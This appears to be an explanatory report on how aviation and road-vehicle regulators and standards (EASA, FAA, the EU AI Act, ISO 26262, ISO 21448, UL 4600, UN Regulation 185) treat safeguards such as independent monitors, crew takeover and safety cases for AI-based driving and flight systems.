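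### Errors with no simple checker

Auto GCAS can rely on a map to avoid mountains, but lorries move, so a car's monitor has to detect them itself, which is the task the AI got wrong.

Radar is the obvious second sensor for the trailer, but overhead signs and bridges also return strong echoes. To avoid braking for them, many car radars filter out stationary objects at motorway speed. A monitor with that filter might miss a trailer standing across the road. Without the filter, it would detect the trailer but might also brake hard under bridges.

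Simulations run after the Tempe crash suggest that separate sensors, such as those behind the Volvo's own emergency braking, can still help a lot. But Uber had switched that braking off, partly because the two radars interfered with each other, so an existing monitor can't always just be left on alongside the AI.

Automatic emergency braking, which monitors human drivers, also provides evidence from ordinary roads. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS found in 2017 that cars with automatic braking and a collision warning had half as many police-reported crashes into the vehicle ahead as cars without them. Her 2022 study found that braking systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27% overall, but it found no reduction on dark roads without street lights. A camera-based AI is also likely to perform poorly in those conditions, so the overall figure would overstate the protection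 such a monitor provides.

A monitor can also detect when the AI is outside the conditions it was trained for. It only has to flag inputs that look unfamiliar, not work out the right answer. Shiyu Liang and colleagues (2018) tested such a detector on small photographs. Set to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for an earlier method.

In a car that processes ten images a second, flagging the other 5% of familiar images would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. The designer could require several alarms in a row, but the system would then respond more slowly. Street scenes are also harder than single photographs. In a 2022 study by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, the best method wrongly flagged about a quarter of the ordinary pixels in simulated streets when set to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to strange objects. And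 if a network classifies a white trailer under a bright sky as sky with high confidence, the detector may not flag the trailer at all.

*Certified Control* (2021) proposes that the AI supply evidence that the monitor can check. To show that the lane is clear, the AI might have to submit laser measurements of the road surface ahead. Finding suitable measurements can be complicated, but checking that they lie on the road and leave no large gaps is simple. In the trailer example, the laser would hit the trailer and return no measurements from the road behind it. The AI could not produce the evidence, so the monitor would brake however the network had classified the trailer. The check would still depend on the laser, and if heavy rain or fog obstructed it, the car would have to slow down or stop even on an empty road.

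## What aviation authorities and standards require

Aviation authorities judge safeguards by rules that predate AI and start from the harm a failure could cause. EASA has proposed rules for AI, but they were still drafts in September 2026. Until they are final, a manufacturer has to fit its neural network into the older rules and agree with the authority on how to handle anything they don't cover.

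### From severity to assurance level

The central rule for airliner systems is section 25.1309, which appears in similar form in the American regulations and EASA's certification specifications. The applicant lists the ways each function could fail, called failure conditions, and rates how bad the effects would be. The official guidance gives a target for each rating.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
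|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much higher workload, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload | 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D |
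| No safety effect | A broken film screen | None | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes from older accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so

0.000001 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour for each

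The probability targets apply to random failures, and the assurance level replaces them for design mistakes. Two SAE International documents from December 2023 set out the usual methods. ARP4754B covers aircraft system development, and ARP4761A covers the safety analyses.

A neural network, though, has a measurable error rate, which may be far too high. Suppose the runway-marking network puts its mark in the wrong place on one approach in 1,000, without warning, and each flight lasts two hours. That is one wrong mark per 2,000 flight hours, 50 times the limit for a major failure condition. Either the network has to become 50 times more accurate, or an independent check has to catch at least 98% of the wrong marks.

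### When a monitor can lower the level

A component that could cause a catastrophic failure by itself needs level A. The SAE method lets the designer divide the rigour between two independent components if both would have to go wrong to cause the failure.

| Severity of the joint failure | One component alone | Two independent components |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A and the other at C or above, or both at B |
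| Hazardous | B | One at B and the other at D or above, or both at C |

Each component's level must be at least as high as its own failure would justify. The two must also be independent in both function and development, so a camera-based network and a satellite-navigation monitor might not qualify if both relied on the same runway database.

Under this method, an automatic landing system could combine a network at level C with a monitor at level A. EASA is more cautious, and its initial ban on AI components with level A or B items rules out putting both the network and the monitor at level B. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA does not allow the network a lower level simply because it is one part of a larger system, so even the combination of A and C is doubtful for now. The monitor would still lower the chance that a wrong output reaches the flight controls, but the applicant could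 not count on doing less work on the network.

Small drones have their own route in ASTM F3269, which puts the demanding work into the monitor and the backup.

### When the crew counts as protection

How the crew responds to a failure affects how severely the failure condition is rated. If the runway mark disappears and a warning appears, the pilots look out of the window or break off the approach, so the failure may be rated only minor. If the mark is wrong and there is no warning, the pilots may follow it, so the condition is more severe and the network needs a higher assurance level.

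To get credit for a crew action, the applicant must show that the pilots will recognise the problem, have time to respond, and need no exceptional skill or strength. The action must not keep them from other safety tasks. According to official guidance, it is impractical to calculate the probability of pilot error, so if the action passes these tests, the applicant may assume that the crew will always carry it out.

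This all-or-nothing credit is generous. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error once per 1,000 hours, always with a warning, and crews mishandle one warning in 100. The analysis would count no accidents from this cause, but the real rate would be one per 100,000 hours, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. An error that triggers no warning should earn no credit.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes exposed a weakness in Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Applicants seeking approval for significant design changes to airliners must now use realistic pilot reaction times in their safety assessments and give the FAA the assumptions and data behind them. They must also disclose any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew, which would include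 many uses of AI. The act ordered an expert review of assumptions about pilots, but it did not replace the four-second figure with another.

ARP4761A later added cascading effects analysis, a method that traces how one failure spreads through other systems. On the 737 MAX, it would have shown that a failed sensor could set off the crew's other alarms as well as MCAS. Engineers could then have tested pilots with all the alarms at once. An applicant whose safety assessment relies on a pilot to correct an AI should expect to run a similar test.

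### EASA's proposed rules for AI

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness, suggested ways to comply and explanatory guidance. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2), but not the advanced automation of Level 3. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales, the simulator maker CAE and Amazon among the members of the group that helped draft it.

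The proposal has three main parts:

- **AI assurance** covers the requirements, data, training and tests behind a model, and what happens after approval. Organisations would have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records, Halldale reported.
- **Human factors** covers the person's role, including alerts, training, and how to override the AI and recover. In EASA's words, placing a human in the loop "is not enough", and authorities should ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.
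- **Ethics** covers matters such as privacy, unfair bias and loss of skill.

The ethics part overlaps with flight safety. For example, a virtual co-pilot that misunderstands some accents would be unfair to pilots who have them and dangerous for everyone on board. In his November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller linked the ethics objectives to articles of the EU AI Act and showed that some apply from Level 1 and others only from Level 2. EASA had also moved over-reliance on AI from ethics to human factors, where designers can test for it.

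According to CAE, an applicant would have to assess the ordinary ways a system can fail and the hazards specific to AI before seeking approval. EASA told Halldale that it classifies systems by their authority and then adjusts the assurance requirements to their effect on safety. The runway marker, for example, has little authority because the pilot still flies the approach, but at level C it needs extensive data and tests. A virtual co-pilot that rearranges the crew's routine paperwork might be only level D, but if it makes some decisions itself, its designers have to show that the pilot knows what it has done and can take the task back.

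Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA hopes the framework will also leave room for experiments with AI in "lower-risk areas". This matters mostly for offices, workshops and training schools, where a wrong answer does not necessarily affect an aircraft.

### What pilots objected to

EASA accepted comments until 10 March 2026. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also objects to black-box systems.

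This conflicts with the proposal, since a Level 2B system makes some decisions under supervision. More test data would not resolve the disagreement, because the pilots object to who decides as well as to how reliably the system works. They also want their flight data protected from punitive or commercial use, and would allow its use only with their collective consent. That could restrict the data available for training and monitoring, but without protection, pilots who fear punishment may report fewer problems.

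EASA has replied publicly that its framework deliberately sets limits, such as the cap on criticality and the ban on learning in service. These limits address the risk of a bad decision, but EASA does not accept that AI should make no decisions. The dispute may not affect airliners for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at Level 3B before 2050.

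AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its formal responses on the proposal. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would connect the general requirements to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that it may have to amend, from aircraft design and drone operations to pilot licensing and ground handling. Without these amendments, it would be unclear how the detailed specifications apply to the approval of a particular aircraft.

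### Which documents bind an applicant

EASA's certification specifications, including section 25.1309, become mandatory for a project when EASA includes them in the project's agreed certification basis. The same applies to the special conditions that EASA writes for new features.

Applicants can comply by following standards such as ARP4754B and DO-178C, or they may propose another method if they can show that the result is as good. Few do this, because the authority already knows how to judge the standard methods.

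EASA's Concept Paper and NPA 2025-07 are not binding on their own, but an applicant must meet any guidance that EASA writes into a special condition for its project. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA had already done this for several manufacturers and suppliers, and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

The UK CAA has consulted on a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, which states that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. The condition draws on EASA's framework.

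### The FAA's approach

The FAA has no equivalent of NPA 2025-07. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a strategy and creates no new obligations. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its seven principles:

- use the existing safety system, and add new methods only where it is clearly inadequate
- make AI safe, and also use it to improve safety
- avoid treating AI as a person, so that its designers stay accountable
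- separate "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes in service
- proceed in small steps, starting with functions that can do little harm
- gain experience first where the risk is lower, such as on experimental aircraft, drones or cargo flights
- rely on standards that the industry develops by consensus

The ban on personification has a practical purpose, because if an applicant describes a network as a crew member that made a poor decision, it is less clear which company has to correct the design.

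The FAA settles new questions through issue papers, which record what it and an applicant have agreed for one project. Collins Aerospace went through this process for a network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computing, and the pilot could still ignore its advice. The resulting issue paper can support approvals under several FAA equipment standards, so Collins does not have to negotiate the same evidence again for each one.

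| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | General requirements, then approvals | Individual projects, then general standards |
| Tool for current projects | Special conditions and related project documents | Issue papers |
| First applications | Up to level C, without learning in service | Low-risk functions such as level D advice, without learning in service |
| Main published document | NPA 2025-07, a draft rule | The 2024 roadmap, a strategy |

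Under EASA's approach, a company learns earlier what it will have to prove, but the general requirements may not suit an untried design. The FAA's approach tests the evidence on a real product, but other companies remain unsure what they will have to prove, because an issue paper concerns one applicant and approving a level D adviser gives little guidance on how to approve a system that could cause an accident.

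The difference causes the most trouble when a manufacturer wants to sell the same aircraft in both markets. The two authorities have an agreement that lets each rely on much of the other's work, but it does not oblige EASA to accept a method of compliance that the FAA devised for one project. The manufacturer should therefore keep full training records from the start, even if only EASA asks for them, because it cannot recreate them later.

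The targets in the first table are for airliners. For the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, FAA guidance accepts a catastrophic failure probability of one in a million per hour and software at level C. A level C network could therefore have a much larger role in a four-seat aeroplane than in an airliner. But the network would be no more reliable in the smaller aeroplane, where the target is less strict because fewer people are on board and because expensive safety equipment might otherwise never be fitted.

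### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires safeguards for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that aircraft designers also use. Article 12 requires a system to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that describe its limits and known risks.

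Article 14 requires effective human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

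The article qualifies this list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". Even so, an AI flying an aircraft could hardly satisfy the last item before landing.

These articles do not apply directly to aircraft or cars. Article 2(2), as replaced by Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section B of the act's Annex I from nearly all of it. Only the rule that classifies the system, a new article on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws, apply in full. The aviation entry in Section B is in fact worded around drones and their equipment. For crewed aircraft the requirements arrive only through aviation law, by the following route:

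1. The AI Act sets out its requirements, including Articles 12 to 14, in Section 2 of Chapter III.
2. Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, tells the Commission to take that section into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components.
3. EASA drafts the technical requirements, as it has begun to do in NPA 2025-07.
4. The Commission amends its detailed regulations, and EASA issues the final specifications.
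5. The manufacturer shows that its aircraft complies.

The original AI Act added the instruction in step 2 for airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The 2026 regulation extended it to aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. EASA had already planned to cover aerodromes, so the regulation gives that work a firmer legal basis.

The instruction binds the Commission, which must take the requirements "into account" but need not copy them. EASA can therefore ask for an override where the act requires a stop button, or for a recorder that suits an aircraft. But manufacturers cannot tell exactly what they must do until steps 3 and 4 are complete. The amendments to sector law have applied since 27 July 2026, while the act's own high-risk rules for products start on 2 August 2028.

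The 2026 regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI used only for convenience or to optimise performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that recommends altitudes to save fuel might be exempt if the worst a bad recommendation could do is waste fuel. The applicant would still have to show this in a safety assessment.

The new Article 60a lets member states permit trials of high-risk AI in real conditions before approval. The developer must agree a test plan with the authority, and the trials must still comply with aviation law. For example, a country could use this to gather evidence on a drone's landing system, but it could not waive the ordinary flight permissions.

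### What each safeguard needs for approval

An older rule, Section 25.1329, already requires a shutdown mechanism for airliner autopilots. Each pilot must have a quick way to disengage the autopilot, which in practice is a button on the control wheel or stick. The rule would also apply to an autopilot that uses AI. The table lists this rule with the sources for the other safeguards, as they stood in September 2026 unless it gives a later date.

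| Safeguard | Source | Legal force | Evidence an authority can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew corrects a failure | Section 25.1309 and its guidance | Binding for the project; the guidance is one way to comply | A clear warning, enough time, and trials with realistic alarms |
| Person approves or supervises the AI | NPA 2025-07, reflecting Article 14 | Draft; binding only through a special condition | A workable role, training, and tests in normal and abnormal conditions |
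| Explanations | EASA's Concept Paper and NPA 2025-07 | Guidance and draft | Proof that they are valid, timely and useful to the person who gets them |
| Traceability | DO-178C for ordinary software; ED-324/ARP6983 for trained models | Accepted method; unpublished draft in October 2026 | Links from requirements to data, model versions and tests |
| Operating records | Flight recorder rules; EASA's guidance on AI data | Binding for recorders; guidance for the AI's own data | Recorder approval, plus enough data to reconstruct the AI's behaviour |
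| Shutdown mechanism | Section 25.1329 for autopilots; Article 14 indirectly | Binding for autopilots; not directly binding for other AI | Tests showing that the crew can disengage it and keep control |
| Independent monitor | ARP4754B and ARP4761A; ASTM F3269 for drones | Methods of compliance | Proof of independence, and an assurance level that matches the hazard |

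## What vehicle authorities and standards require

Under ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, car makers can take into account a driver's ability to prevent harm. Aviation engineers start from how bad a failure would be, but engineers using ISO 26262 also estimate how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters and how easily someone could avoid the harm. The requirements for the equipment are therefore less strict if a capable driver could prevent the harm. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers usually write it into their suppliers' contracts.

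### What a driver is worth

Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 (practically never) to E4 (more than 10% of driving time).
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (no real difficulty) to C3 (fewer than 90% of people could avoid the harm).

The ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard uses a lookup table, but for ratings above zero a sum gives the same answer:

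S + E + C = 10 for ASIL D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A

A lower total needs only the manufacturer's ordinary quality management, or QM.

A fault in a lane-keeping system could pull a car towards the next lane on a motorway. This could be fatal (S3), and many cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on motorways (E4). The ASIL then depends on how easily the driver can keep control of the car.

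| What the driver faces | People who would avoid harm | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak pull that a normal grip stops | At least 99% | C1, simply controllable | B |
| A stronger pull that needs a prompt correction | 90% to 99% | C2, normally controllable | C |
| A jerk that is over before most people react | Under 90% | C3, difficult to control | D |

A manufacturer can lower the required Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) by up to two levels by fitting a steering motor too weak to overpower the driver. Dropping from ASIL D to ASIL C relaxes the target for dangerous random hardware failures by a factor of ten, from fewer than one per 100 million hours to fewer than one per 10 million.

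The evidence for this credit can be weak. ISO 26262 treats a trial in which 20 out of 20 people cope as reasonable support for a C2 rating, but such a trial shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 86% of people would cope. Showing the 90% needed for C2 takes 29 people without a failure, and showing the 99% needed for C1 takes 299. A C1 rating, which earns the most credit, therefore usually rests on expert judgement.

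In the test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, only 72% of the supervising drivers avoided the obstacle. That result would put the hazard in C3, so the manufacturer could not count the driver as reducing the risk.

### When nobody is driving

A passenger in the back of a robotaxi cannot correct the steering, so engineers have to rate nearly every serious hazard C3. The same applies to a fallback user who is watching a film, if the danger develops in less than the takeover time. Nor can remote assistants help with hazards that unfold in two seconds.

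The standard can still give some credit for what other road users can do to avoid harm. If a robotaxi slows down without reason, the driver behind may be able to brake, but a pedestrian can do little about a car that fails to stop.

With controllability fixed at 3, the manufacturer can lower the ASIL only by reducing severity or exposure. A shuttle limited to 30 km/h might injure the people in another car without killing them, which gives S2 + E4 + C3 = 9, or ASIL C. If it could kill a pedestrian at that speed, the hazard stays at ASIL D. Restricting the shuttle to roads without pedestrians would reduce exposure, provided people stay off those roads.

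Engineers must rate the hazard as if the car had no internal safety mechanisms, so adding a monitor does not change the rating. They then use those mechanisms to meet the requirement that results from the rating.

### Splitting a requirement between the AI and its monitor

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two independent channels, which is called ASIL decomposition. They can split an ASIL D requirement into D and QM, C and A, or B and B. They write the original level in brackets, so B(D) means a channel built to level B that helps meet a level D requirement.

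For a neural network, the attractive split is QM(D) for the network and D(D) for the monitor, because the network then needs no ASIL for that requirement. Aviation practice is stricter, since the equivalent split leaves the less rigorous component at level C, and EASA does not always allow even that.

Each channel must be able to meet the requirement by itself. If the requirement is to brake for a stationary vehicle, the monitor must detect the trailer without help from the network, so a radar that filters out stationary objects would not qualify. The engineers must also show that no shared cause can disable both channels. Together, the two channels must still meet the hardware failure target for the original level.

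Splitting also protects only against missed braking. Because either channel can apply the brakes, the monitor adds a new source of false braking. Each channel that can command the brakes must therefore meet the requirement not to brake hard on an empty road, unless something else limits that command.

ISO 26262 does not explain how to build a neural network to ASIL B, a gap that ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to help fill.

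### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it does not apply when a car with no fault classifies a trailer as sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such errors under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It also covers misuse that the manufacturer could foresee, such as a driver covering the cabin camera with a banknote.

Engineers look for a weakness in the system and a triggering condition that exposes it. In the trailer example, the weakness is that the network recognises vehicles poorly from the side, and the trigger is a white trailer against a bright sky. The engineers can then add a sensor, improve the training data, or keep the system switched off in low sun. They consider severity and controllability but do not assign an ASIL, because a more rigorous process for preventing faults would not improve the network's recognition of trailers.

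Dangerous situations that nobody has thought of are harder to handle. Engineers search for them by driving and simulating until they can argue that few remain. If a manufacturer accepts one dangerous miss per million hours, its cars would have to drive about three million hours without a miss to show with 95% confidence that they meet that limit. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years, and retraining the network could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

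Manufacturers therefore combine driving with simulation, track tests and analysis. They need some way to show that the pieces add up.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman was its main author. It contains long lists of topics, called prompts, that a safety case must address or give a reason for leaving out. It sets no minimum distance of testing or maximum crash rate.

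Many prompts concern unwritten jobs that drivers used to do. Somebody still has to notice a burning smell, see that a passenger has not closed the door, or wipe mud off a sensor. If the safety case assigns such a job to a cleaner or a remote assistant, it needs evidence that this person will do it.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robotaxi will stop safely if the main computer fails, and supports this with tests in which engineers disconnected the computer at various speeds. An assessor working through the prompts might ask what happens in a tunnel with no shoulder, how the car checks that the backup computer works, and whether passengers will step out into traffic after the stop. To support a claim that remote staff answer within 30 seconds, the manufacturer would need evidence from both ordinary days and days like that of the San Francisco power cut.

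The manufacturer also has to choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that would show if a claim is false. For the claim about remote staff, an indicator could be the share of requests still waiting after 30 seconds. If that share rises above the limit, the argument no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

UL 4600 is voluntary, and so is the guidance in BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems*, which covers the design, testing and later monitoring of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The BSI guidance exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published, so it will take years to affect most cars on the road.

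### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted two texts that bring the safety case into international vehicle rules. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. The drafters aimed for the same technical requirements in both.

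The requirements fall into four parts, shown here with the trailer example.

| Part | What the manufacturer must do | What it could mean for the trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited procedures from design to the end of service | Someone is responsible for following up missed obstacles |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | A claim that the car stops for stationary vehicles, with its limits |
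| Testing | Use simulation, tracks and real roads, and show that the simulation is credible | Thousands of simulated trailers, some repeated on a track |
| In-service monitoring | Investigate and report safety-relevant events | A report on the crash and a corrected safety case |

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft required a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than average driving, which includes drunk and drowsy drivers, but the text gives no number for it. Sidley notes that the requirements are qualitative, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

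Authorities can audit the manufacturer and demand demonstrations or further tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes guidance on these confirmatory tests, with explanations and examples beside the legal text.

The two texts have different legal status. GTR 26 was formally established on 24 June. Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the European Union, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. GTR 26 places no duties on manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin that process, and to give written notice with reasons if it decides it cannot adopt the rules.

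Regulation 185 is not yet in force, because its objection period runs until the end of January 2027. Under the United Nations notice of 30 July, it will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends unless more than one-fifth of members object. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which the notice contradicts.

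Work on Regulation 185 has already resumed. In September, Britain listed requirements that have no instructions for assessing them, and instructions that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Without such instructions, two authorities could check the same requirement differently, or one might not check it at all. The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, according to its request, also on GlobalAutoRegs.

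Britain has also asked whether to approve an automated driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do for lamps and tyres. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several manufacturers without repeating the whole assessment. But the supplier might withhold information that the car maker needs, and it could be unclear which of them is responsible after a crash.

### Approval in the European Union

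The European Union has approved fully automated vehicles under its own rules since 2022. These rules cover automated valet parking and vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route. Level 3 cars come under UN Regulation 157 instead. The EU AI Act applies to cars only through vehicle law and to aircraft only through aviation law.

The European Commission requires manufacturers to pass tests and submit documents on their safety management and safety concept, citing the complexity of these systems. It defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service and situation. This benchmark is ordinary manual driving, so it may be easier to meet than the UN's benchmark of a careful driver.

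A vehicle that people can also drive may switch between manual and fully automated driving only while it is stationary, so nobody has to take the wheel at speed. Each approval comes with an identification number for the relevant software, which helps inspectors check whether a car is running the version the authority assessed.

Most of these vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. A company would need two years to register 3,000 identical robotaxis, about as many as Waymo has in its fleet. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted extra technical requirements for automated valet parking so that it could lift the limit for that use first. Cars parking this way may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path. The regulation lists the test scenarios, including an object behind a bend on a ramp, but the approval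 authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

Approval does not settle where a vehicle may operate, because member states keep the right to regulate traffic and local transport services.

### Self-certification, recalls and permits in the United States

An American manufacturer certifies its own cars against federal safety standards, none of which covers how an automated driving system drives. If a car has ordinary controls and meets the standards for brakes, lights and crash protection, the manufacturer can add the system without federal approval. A car with no steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards written with a driver in mind, and the law has limited each manufacturer to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year.

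NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, though companies usually start recalls themselves. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses. By then, Austin's school district had counted about 20 such incidents. The remedy was new software, but in January another Waymo car in Austin passed a bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, a mistake the software update did not address.

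States decide who may operate on their roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, and a second regulator controls paid passenger services. In Arizona, companies mainly have to certify that they meet the state's conditions. Suspending a state permit can be faster than a recall. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise recalled the software the following month.

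The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and is meant to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy GTR 26 into its regulations, although the UN text could still influence what American regulators regard as good evidence. Proposed topics for NHTSA's updated voluntary guidance include safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance.

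### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. That protection ends when the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys.

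The act also makes it a crime for these companies to give the authorities false safety information or withhold required information. Cruise did something similar in California. The main system is not yet running. The government is preparing the detailed regulations and plans to complete them in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services available earlier.

China has moved faster to binding rules, publishing a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries, and applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the fallback user does not take over, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition and be able to change lanes to do so, so a car that can only stop in its own lane would apparently not comply.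 China's representative told UN colleagues in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

### Safety cases or fixed tests

The UN texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March. American law, by contrast, requires federal standards to be specific and objective.

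A fixed test might require a car at 100 km/h to stop for a white trailer in bright sunshine. Any laboratory could repeat it, a small authority could afford it, and the manufacturer could not explain away a collision. But a car that passes 100 such runs could still fail in up to 3% of similar situations, at 95% confidence. Manufacturers can also design for the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and a developer could unintentionally produce a similar result by training a network on pictures of the test track.

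No practical amount of testing before sale would prove that a self-driving car is safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause fewer deaths per mile than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would take about 12 years to cover that distance. Regulators therefore have to accept an argument from indirect evidence, which a safety case at least puts in writing.

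The industry associations OICA and CLEPA welcomed the UN approach because they think it ensures safety while leaving room for innovation. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research at Warwick, argues in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that common, technology-neutral rules will prevent the fragmented approaches that have made extra work for developers. Neither argument shows that an authority will recognise a weak safety case.

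Critics have reason to worry that safety cases are biased. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in 2011 that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

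A developer that overlooks a hazard will also leave it out of the safety case. Uber's software made no provision for pedestrians outside marked crossings, and a safety case written by the same team might not have mentioned them either. UL 4600's prompts and independent assessors are meant to catch such omissions, but this works only if the assessors have enough time and expertise. Countries that apply Regulation 185 will normally accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the least demanding authority and then sell the car in all those countries.

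Some proposals would rely even less on tests. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested an "AI management system", under which authorities would check how a company handles data, training and changes, and would not need to issue a new approval for each model update. The FAA's objection to the draft aviation standard, that a good process can still produce a bad model, could also be raised here.

The two approaches can work together. IRT SystemX (2020) published a French position that authorities should audit the manufacturer's methods and test the vehicle's performance, with driving scenarios linking the two. The EU's valet parking rules come close to this. In the trailer example, the authority could choose the trailer's colour, angle and lighting on the day of the test, so that the manufacturer could not prepare for just one scene. A failure would disprove part of the safety case, but the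 manufacturer would still have to justify the rest of it if the car passed.

### What each safeguard needs for approval on the road

The table shows the position in late 2026. UN regulations bind manufacturers only in countries that apply them.

| Safeguard | Source | Legal force | Evidence an authority or assessor can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver corrects the system | ISO 26262; UN Regulation 171 | Voluntary; binding | Trials showing that drivers can cope; attention checks that work |
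| Fallback user takes over | UN Regulation 157; UN Regulation 185 | Binding; not yet in force | A check that the person is available, enough time, and a safe stop if nobody answers |
| Remote assistance | EU Regulation 2022/1426; California's 2026 rules | Binding in the EU; binding in California | Limits on the operator's powers, working links and response times |
| Explanations | No general requirement to explain driving decisions | None | At most, support for another claim in the safety case |
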